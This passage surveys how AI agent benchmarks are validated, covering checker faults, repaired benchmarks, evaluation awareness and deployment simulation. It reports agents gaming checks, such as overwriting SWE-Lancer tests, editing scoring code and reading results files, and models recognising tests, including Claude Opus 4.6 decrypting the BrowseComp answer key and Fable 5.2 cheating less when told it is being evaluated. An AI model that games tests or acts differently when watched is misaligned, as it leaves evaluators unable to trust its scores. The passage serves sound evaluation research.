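Zhu and colleagues turned task validity and outcome validity into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They started from 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences, then combined published reports of faults, advice on software testing and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has 10 checks on tasks, 20 on checkers and 13 on how a benchmark reports its results. For example, an evaluator should clear all data left from earlier rollouts, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and include every correct final state in the reference.

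They applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each check a benchmark met, and ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

The best-known fault is in τ-bench's airline tasks, where the checker counts an unchanged database as success if the customer's request is impossible, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. An agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on these tasks, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks had this fault. A judging model could distinguish an agent that understood the policy from one that did nothing by answering a narrow question, such as whether the agent told the customer why the request was impossible.

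WebArena's checker had two faults that together raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. Its text search ignored irrelevant additions to an answer, and its judging model accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

OSWorld had the opposite problem. Some of its tasks use live websites, and the checker looks for particular elements in the page's code. Changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Because 13 tasks make up about 28% of the section, the score would fall that far only if the agent had completed all 13, so the true loss may have been smaller.

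The checklist also helped its makers repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known security flaws. In one kind of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a guess is right and learns the answer from the delay. The checker only looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This flaw raised measured performance by 32.5%. In another attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. Trial runs passed suspiciously often, and the makers found that agents could contact the server themselves. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

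### When correct work counts as failure

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 rollouts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The agents had operated websites or desktop software, and the published records included their reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two language models from different companies labeled every rollout independently. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the rollouts, including all 74 on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' verdicts. The other 46 have only the models' labels.

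| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker rejected the list. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant got a search engine error and then reached a page that blocks automated visitors. In an OSWorld task, the agent had to find the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery.

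The 95% interval for the overall error rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. For example, if one in ten of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. Another five rollouts remained unclear because their records lacked enough evidence.

The audit covers only failures, so it can't be used to correct a benchmark's scores. Suppose an agent's recorded score is 40%. If the checker rejected correct work in 10.7% of the agent's failures, as in the whole sample, about six more rollouts in 100 should have passed. But some of the 40 successes may be false passes, which would lower the score by an unknown amount.

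The share of failures that are wrongly assigned also depends on how good the agent is. In an invented example, a checker rejects one correct solution in ten and makes no other mistakes. An agent that solves 30 of 100 tasks gets 73 failures, of which three (4%) are wrong. An agent that solves 90 gets 19 failures, of which nine (47%) are wrong. A checker that is accurate enough for weak agents may therefore hide much of the remaining progress of strong ones.

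### Repaired benchmarks and comparisons over time

Several of these benchmarks now have repaired versions. Sierra has corrected the τ-bench airline tasks. For *WebArena Verified*, two people independently labeled each task on four of the sites for ambiguity and other faults, and Caban reports strong agreement between them (κ = 0.83). This figure doesn't measure how often the new checker judges an agent correctly.

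A repaired benchmark can still contain errors. SWE-bench Verified repaired SWE-bench, but its tests still accepted some wrong patches. The OSWorld rollouts that Dong and colleagues audited came from OSWorld-Verified, yet ten of the 57 failure verdicts were wrong. OSWorld 2.0 replaces the old tasks with much longer ones, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

Each repair to a checker makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Suppose an agent scores 60% in spring, but 15% of its failures are correct solutions that the checker wrongly rejected. The benchmark's maintainers then fix the fault, and another agent scores 66% in autumn. The first agent would also have scored 66% with the repaired checker, since 15% of its 40% failure rate is six percentage points. The apparent progress therefore comes entirely from the repair.

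*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can make programs run faster, does not compare scores between versions 1.0 and 1.1. Version 1.1 has different task descriptions and checkers and runs on a different platform. Two agents have a new harness, and two others have a different reasoning setting. An agent with the same name in both versions may therefore have faced different conditions.

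If only the checker has changed, an evaluator who kept the final files or database can apply the new checker to stored rollouts. This costs far less than running the agents again. If the instructions or the environment have changed, the evaluator has to rerun some of the old agents, because they might have acted differently. In either case, the evaluator should report a version number with each score. Hugging Face's version of ThinkingBox, for example, always loads the tasks from release 1.0.

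### Multiplying validities

Faults in the tasks, the simulated users and the checker can all affect the same score. Caban proposes a limit on the validity of the whole evaluation:

*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃.

*V*₁ measures how closely the tasks match the ability the evaluator wants to test. *V*₂ measures how closely results with simulated users match results with real users, and *V*₃ measures how closely the checker agrees with an independent reference. If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban presents this as a conceptual model, not a proven result.

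The formula gives 42% by assuming that the losses are independent. Each value can be read as the share of rollouts that a stage leaves unaffected. If the three kinds of fault never hit the same rollout, they affect 30 + 20 + 25 = 75% of rollouts, and 25% remain sound. If they overlap as much as possible, they affect 30%, and 70% remain sound. Without the assumption of independence, the upper limit is therefore 70%, the smallest of the three values, rather than 42%.

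Overlap is quite likely in practice. For example, an ambiguous refund request can both confuse the simulated customer and lead the evaluator to store the wrong reference database. Caban discusses a different kind of dependence, which arises when models from one company write the tasks, play the users and judge the results. Their shared tendencies can make each stage look more valid than it is, and the true value may fall below the product. Dependence can therefore move the true value in either direction.

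Multiplying the three values would be correct in one special case, where the values were correlations, the relationships were linear, and each stage depended on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. The product would then be the correlation between ability and score. But Caban calculates *V*₁ by subtracting a published error rate from 1, and these error rates measure quite different things.

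| Benchmark | *V*₁ | Where the figure comes from | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 0.62 | An empty agent passed 38% of airline tasks | The retail figure is 6%, which would give 0.94 |
| OSWorld | 0.72 | One agent lost 28 points in the Chrome section | The fault lies in the checker and covers one section |
| SWE-bench | 0.59 | Better tests changed 41% of leaderboard entries | A share of changed entries is not a share of invalid tasks |
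| WebArena | 0.97 | Scores were 1.4–5.2% too high | The fault lies in the checker |

Caban also seems to have swapped two SWE-bench figures. Caban gives 41% for SWE-bench Verified and 24.4% for a smaller version, SWE-bench Lite, but Zhu and colleagues give 24% for Verified. Using the lower figure for Verified would raise *V*₁ from 0.59 to 0.76.

Caban acknowledges that several of these estimates come from the wrong stage or from only part of a benchmark. But even an accurate error rate doesn't show how much information a score has lost. For example, if broken tasks lower every agent's score by 28 points, the ranking stays the same. If false passes and false failures are equally common, the average score may not change.

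Caban doesn't calculate a total for any benchmark. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench use fixed rules, so they have no pair of raters whose agreement could serve as *V*₃, and nobody has published a suitable comparison for WebArena's judging model. The formula is a useful reminder that a good checker can't make up for bad tasks, but evaluators should report the faults at each stage separately instead of multiplying them into one number.

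### Shortcuts

An agent can satisfy the checker without doing the task, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. This can happen when the agent can tamper with the checker, or when the checker measures only part of what the evaluator wants.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive on the same computer that the agent used. Without the password, the agent couldn't read the test files, but it could list their names and overwrite them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace each test with the statement that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without solving any tasks. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping the tests on another machine until the agent has finished.

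The second weakness is harder to remove. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) describes an experiment with Jitskit, software in which AI agents write a data system and repeatedly improve it. The researchers gave it a $50 budget to build a fast key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name. The agent exploited gaps in the written requirements, and the researchers concluded that their money had bought "a more convincing violation of our intent".

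Speed is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the data are safe. If a checker counts only how many values a data store accepts per second, a program that replies "saved" and throws every value away would get an excellent score. If the checker also reads the values back, the program has to keep them, but it could keep them in temporary memory and lose them when the computer restarts. A restart test would catch that, but not a program that loses updates when two users write at the same time. Each test rules out one kind of failure, and the agent can still gain speed by allowing any failure that isn't tested. The paper therefore argues that passing the tests is not enough for systems that serve millions of people.

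Logs from other evaluations contain both kinds of shortcut. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that changed the scoring code to report success, and agents that found a later version of a program in its stored history. Other agents were supposed to reproduce a paper's figures by running its scripts, but read the results from a text file instead.

Faults in a checker do more damage when developers also use it for training, because training rewards false passes as much as real successes. In a follow-up, Microsoft trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ThinkingBox's checks, using tasks outside the benchmark. The model then passed more benchmark tasks in all 20 attempts, which suggests it had learned something useful. Training on the original τ-bench airline tasks could instead have taught a model to do nothing.

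### Finding a checker's mistakes

The cheapest remedy is to run trivial agents, which need no language model, before any real ones. One can return nothing, another can print everything it finds, and a third can give the same answer to every question. If one of them scores 38%, readers need to know that to interpret a real agent's score of 35%. But trivial agents reveal only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test. An agent that returns empty responses would not have found the open archive in SWE-Lancer.

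Evaluators can look for false failures by giving the checker several correct solutions. For the quiet-room task, they could vary the wording of the request and the order of tool calls. At least one complete solution should come from working through the task in the environment, which would have exposed the missing battery in OSWorld. To look for false passes, evaluators can add deliberately wrong solutions, such as a booking with the right request but the wrong resolution on the ticket. Evaluators who write every solution themselves may overlook cases the checker doesn't handle, so people who haven't seen the reference should write some of them.

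Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting tasks that produce surprising results in early trials. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut.

Human audits can find mistakes that nobody anticipated, but they have to cover successes as well as failures. Suppose a benchmark records 60 successes in 100 rollouts. If auditors find that 10% of the successes and 15% of the failures were scored incorrectly, six rollouts move in each direction, and the corrected score is still 60%. An audit of the failures alone would have raised it to 66%. Even when the total doesn't change, the audit helps compare agents, because one agent may benefit from the false passes while another suffers from the false failures.

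Reading the logs can show why an agent passed or failed. The HAL team inspected its own logs and caught the web agents that had looked up a benchmark's dataset. It also found false failures caused by a conflict between the benchmark's instruction to decline uncertain questions and the harness's instructions. Some customer-service agents had charged or refunded more than double the correct amount. A pass-or-fail checker gives those agents the same zero as an agent that did nothing, although an airline would consider the wrong charge much worse.

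Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of τ-bench's airline tasks and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to underestimate the leading agents' pass^5 (success in all five attempts) by nearly 50%. The benchmark also rewarded an agent for doing nothing, so its scores can be too high as well as too low, and no single correction can repair them all.

How thoroughly an evaluator has to read the logs depends on the purpose. To show that an agent sometimes deletes a customer's data, the evaluator needs only a few confirmed cases and should focus on not missing any. To correct a score, the evaluator has to estimate how often each kind of error occurs. Both tasks require complete records, including what the checker received and how it reached its verdict. If a language model reads the logs, people have to check a sample of its conclusions, since it can make the same mistakes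 as any other model used as a judge.

*InferenceBench* (2026), in which agents try to speed up the software that runs language models, adds a check for shortcuts. Its makers compared the verdicts of different judging models and audited some by hand, but they warn that the check may still miss some shortcuts. They also want benchmarks to grade how an agent works, for example whether it measures each change and undoes those that don't help. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's advice to judge the records an agent leaves and not the route it took, but an evaluator can follow both by using the result to decide whether the agent succeeded and the log to decide whether the success was genuine. Grading the method separately makes sense when it is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Otherwise, it would penalize agents that reach a correct result in an unexpected way.

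## When the model can tell that it is being tested

A score can be misleading even if the checker judges every rollout correctly, because the agent may have recognized the test and changed its behavior. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In the 2026 security incidents, models mistook real systems for a simulation. Evaluators also face the opposite case, in which a model correctly suspects that its surroundings are artificial.

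A model's awareness that it is being tested matters more for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. Suppose an airline tests whether an agent can find the 10:15 flight to Oslo. Knowing that the flight is simulated won't help the agent find it. The agent could fail on purpose or look for the answer key, but if it makes an honest attempt, the score still measures its skill. Now suppose the airline tests whether the agent will book a flight without the customer's approval. Asking for approval is easy, and so is skipping it, so the result may depend on whether the agent believes the booking is real.

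An agent that suspects a test may ask because it thinks someone is grading it, or may not ask because no real customer can lose money. Abdelnabi and Salem describe both tendencies in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* A model may try to pass the test, or it may comply more readily with harmful requests because they seem to have no real consequences.

### What gives a test away

The most obvious cue is a familiar format. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. Its reasoning relied largely on signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

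*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of cues that a model is being tested, the task and the environment. Its scenarios asked models to help with research at an AI company, for example by changing another model's values. The models often noted that the stakes were unusually high, which is a cue in the task. Cues in the environment include suspiciously convenient tools, tool output that looks fake and users who don't behave like real people. An inbox with only the three emails needed for the task, or a customer called Jane Doe, could also suggest a test.

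A simulated clock can also look odd. In *Trilemma* (2026), some agents noticed that the clock advanced with each tool call. The study counts this separately from suspecting a test, because an agent can notice an artificial clock and still treat the people and data as real.

Evaluators can fix a fake-looking tool, but they can't always lower the stakes without changing what they are testing. Souly and colleagues point out that the agent's suspicion wouldn't matter if it got the same tasks in real use, since it would be equally suspicious there. But many of the situations that worry safety researchers rarely occur in current use. Adding detail may not help either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in open-weight models, awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked.

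### Identifying a test when asked

In an early study of this ability, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured success with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

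*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a human score of 0.819 on the same test, but it uses only the 500 chat transcripts, so this figure may not be comparable with the overall 0.83.

*EvalDetectBench* repeats the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts. Each model answers up to five questions about a transcript, and its rating of the transcript is the share of answers that indicate a test. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each of the three closed-source model families, the newest model scored highest.

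These scores depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The source of the real transcripts also mattered, because every judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those written by other models. The mix of transcripts probably matters too. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so a model that labeled every chat a test and everything else real would score about 0.60.

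Some models recognize a test only by its format. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models, of which 24 did better than chance and the best scored 0.714. They then used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. One Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. The earlier score still matters for standard benchmarks, which have the format the model recognizes, but it doesn't show that the model would recognize a test written in an ordinary style.

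### Recognizing a test unprompted

The question itself may give a model an idea it wouldn't otherwise have had. The model also reads the whole transcript, whereas an agent may have to act at step three. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning during the original rollouts. They looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade its work.

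| Source of the rollouts | Labeled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests of scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but while working it often didn't mention being tested. The zeros for SWE-bench and AIME are unsurprising because neither is an alignment test.

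Other evaluators have found large differences between models. In the scenarios run by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later treated the situation as real.

According to Forkast, the testing organization Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that some Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from near zero to close to that of US models within a few months.

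A model can mention tests less often without recognizing fewer of them. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic's system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model could often distinguish them from real use without saying so. Apollo and other outside evaluators who see only a model's words can miss this.

Developers can also use interpretability tools, which read information from a model's internal activity. Anthropic used them on Claude Mythos 5.2 and had a judge rate the evidence of test awareness in each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made. 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).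 These figures can't be compared with Apollo's, because Apollo counted what models say.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the tests.

### The BrowseComp case

Recognizing a test can also affect the result when the test measures ability. While answering questions from BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes the case.

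In a correction to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that an improved search of the logs found 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again, and the agents still got eight of the 11 right, so the overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. The 11 cases include every kind of unintended solution the search found, so recognizing the test may account for only some of them.

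Evaluators can therefore still learn a lot from the corrected score about how well Opus 4.6 searches the web. The case also shows that a model may work out which benchmark it is taking without a hint from the evaluator, and that this can help it find the answers. Keeping the answer key out of reach would have prevented this shortcut, but the model could still have recognized the test.

### Acting differently in a test

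To find out whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, researchers can change that belief and keep the task the same. In November 2026, peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment that deliberately offers a chance to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of rollouts. The older Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

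Fable 5.2 also cheated much less often than other models across peralice's whole set of honeypots, in about 10% of rollouts. But it cheated on a Terminal-Bench task whose flaws were unintentional. The honeypots may therefore make the model look more honest than it is. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The agents had to decide what to do when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests, so the scores understated how safe they were in practice.

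In a further experiment, telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real objective improved their results substantially, and giving them a false objective made the results much worse. For example, an agent might push past a restriction if it thinks the test measures persistence, but stop if it thinks the test measures caution. Such beliefs could also explain the large effect on Fable 5.2, since peralice added a line saying that the benchmark measured behavior.

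*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* similarly found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability than when it described the user as testing its boundaries. An average over both cases could show little effect of awareness even if awareness strongly influenced each one.

This may be one reason other studies found only small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1 percent, and another in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. The models also differ, and some may recognize a test without acting differently.

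A change in wording can also affect behavior for reasons other than making the model suspect a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Both statements may have made the models take the request more seriously.

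Researchers can also try to remove or add a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behavior increased when awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a count of how often models mention tests, although the intervention may change more than the model's belief about the test.

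Evaluators can't use a detection score to correct a safety score. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of recognition, behavior and control, and only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. Even Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 can't be used as a correction. It is the share of transcripts in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice, but as cheema objects, the system card doesn't report whether those choices became safer or by how much.

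### Comparing a test with real use

A realism rating measures how easily a judge can distinguish a test from real use. Souly and colleagues collected records of their own staff using Claude Code, summarized the tasks and gave them to models in the test environment. Because the tasks were the same, any remaining difference between the real and simulated transcripts had to come mainly from the environment. Models then saw one transcript of each kind and had to pick the simulated one. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

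Souly and colleagues built the environment by reconstructing Claude Code's tools, its pattern of requests and the way it manages memory. Sonnet 4.5 rated the result more realistic than the original testing software in 74% of comparisons. But when the high-stakes research tasks replaced ordinary ones, models could again distinguish the transcripts from real use. A good realism rating on ordinary tasks therefore doesn't carry over to a test of sabotage in the same environment.

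The researchers used their own staff's records, so they didn't need customers' conversations, but this limited the comparison to the kinds of work done at one institute. All the real transcripts also came from Sonnet 4.5, so a model might have noticed differences in writing style as well as in realism.

### Building tests from real conversations

Williams and colleagues start with real conversations instead of trying to imitate them. Their method, deployment simulation, predicts how often a new model will misbehave after release:

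1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use a judging model to count each kind of misbehavior.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare the results.

GPT-5.2 labeled 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases in which the rate of a banned kind of content changed by at least half between models. OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts did so in seven. Over all 20 kinds of misbehavior tracked for GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

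A realistic conversation can still produce a bad estimate. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had done a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation's software and the real product's. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* makes the more general point that a model may believe a test is real and still behave differently in actual use if the test represents that use badly.

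The method also works for only one reply. An airline could cut off a past conversation just before its agent offered a flight and let a new agent continue. But the real customer can't respond to the new offer, so from then on the airline would need a simulated customer, with the problems that brings.

Agents that use tools are harder still to test realistically, because a new agent may request a file or run a command that the old one didn't. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools for about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources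 and 49.5% when it had them, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. A stronger judge might still find differences.

### Cost, privacy and rare failures

OpenAI already had the conversations, but it still had to generate new replies and have a judge read them. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. Testing a coding agent also requires old versions of the code and records of its tools, which a company may not have kept.

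Privacy limits who can use this method and what the sample covers. The ChatGPT sample included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the predictions may not hold for those uses. Outside evaluators generally can't see users' conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post.

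They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. With WildChat, the predicted rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It's an easy first check, but it consists of chats, so it provides little evidence about agents that work with tools.

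Real conversations also contain few dangerous situations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Evaluators therefore still need artificial tests to look for such failures, although models recognize those tests most easily. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) accordingly lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

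For those artificial tests, a developer can try to suppress the model's awareness by changing its internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. Adjusting its internal activity made it behave during the test as it did with real users. This method needs no private conversations, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. It also tests an altered model, so the developer has to check that the alteration hasn't otherwise changed the conduct being measured.

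## Varied, held-out and generated environments

Even a realistic, carefully checked environment can't show how an agent would do in a different one. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its test should differ from anything its developers could prepare for. The material an evaluator keeps back for this purpose is called a holdout. The paper, from the Princeton group that runs HAL, distinguishes four levels of generality.

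| Claim about the agent | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does one task under fixed conditions | Grade-school mathematics problems | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| It does one task as conditions change | Booking flights after a website changes its layout | Cases from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| It does any task in one domain | Browsing the web | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
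| It works across domains | Browsing the web and controlling a robot | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

An airline can test its agent with new bookings if the agent will only ever book flights on the current website. If the airline plans to redesign the site, the test should include redesigned pages that the developers haven't seen. To claim that the agent can handle any customer request, the airline has to hold out whole types of request, such as those about lost luggage.

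Only eight of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable holdout or a stated plan to add one. Another 17 had no holdout of any kind and didn't mention adding one. Many papers didn't state how general a claim their benchmarks were meant to support, so Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess.

Holdouts matter especially for agents because developers can write knowledge of the test into the harness. The agent STeP once led WebArena's leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For example, to find a user's profile on the forum, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address.

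Such a procedure fails if the site changes its addresses. If each procedure has a 1% chance of breaking and a task needs 30 of them, the task will fail about 26% of the time. STeP's developers wanted to build reusable procedures for known tasks, so the design suited their purpose. But a company choosing an agent for other websites could easily have misread the score. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do much worse on unfamiliar sites, though they didn't test this.

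### Training in one environment, testing in another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much training in one environment helps in others. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely.

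They first split the tasks in five environments into easy and hard, based on how well the 7B model did on them before training. The table shows the 7B model's scores, out of 100, on the hard test tasks.

| Environment | What the agent does | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Shops online | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | Answers questions with a search engine | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
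| TextCraft | Crafts items from Minecraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | Does chores in a simulated home | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | Moves objects in a grid of rooms | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks greatly improved performance on hard tasks in the same environment. On WebShop, it raised scores on hard tasks by 60 points, compared with 64 points from training on the hard tasks themselves.

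Transfer to other environments was much weaker. The next table gives the 7B model's scores on all test tasks, with the training environment in bold.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
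| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The 7B model gained 41 points on average in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. An agent's score in a familiar environment can therefore greatly overstate its skill in a new one, and an evaluator who doesn't know where a model trained can't tell whether a test score reflects performance in a familiar environment or a new one.

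Training in one environment improved scores more in similar environments. Training on SearchQA, for example, raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, apparently because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction.

Training on BabyAI, by contrast, cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had come to depend on BabyAI's lists of available actions, which WebShop doesn't provide. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so this can't be the full explanation.

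Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. Its score in the first environment fell by only about two points on average, although its TextCraft score fell by nine after training on SearchQA. In their table, the model's score in the second environment was lower than that of a model trained only there in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20, although they report that it matches or exceeds that score.

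Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mixture. Because these runs used every environment for training, they can't show how the model would do in a new one. All these results come from two small, old models and one training algorithm, so current models that have trained in many more environments may transfer better.

### The same task in changed surroundings

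An evaluator can also keep the task fixed and change only the conditions around it, which tests the second level of generality in the first table.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this with 15 models on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They made three kinds of change:

- They injected faults, such as failed logins and tool errors, with a probability of 20%.
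- They altered the tools' interfaces, for example their naming conventions and data formats.
- They had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction that were supposed to mean the same.

The score for each kind of change is the agent's accuracy with the change divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and altered interfaces, but scores for reworded instructions differed considerably between models.

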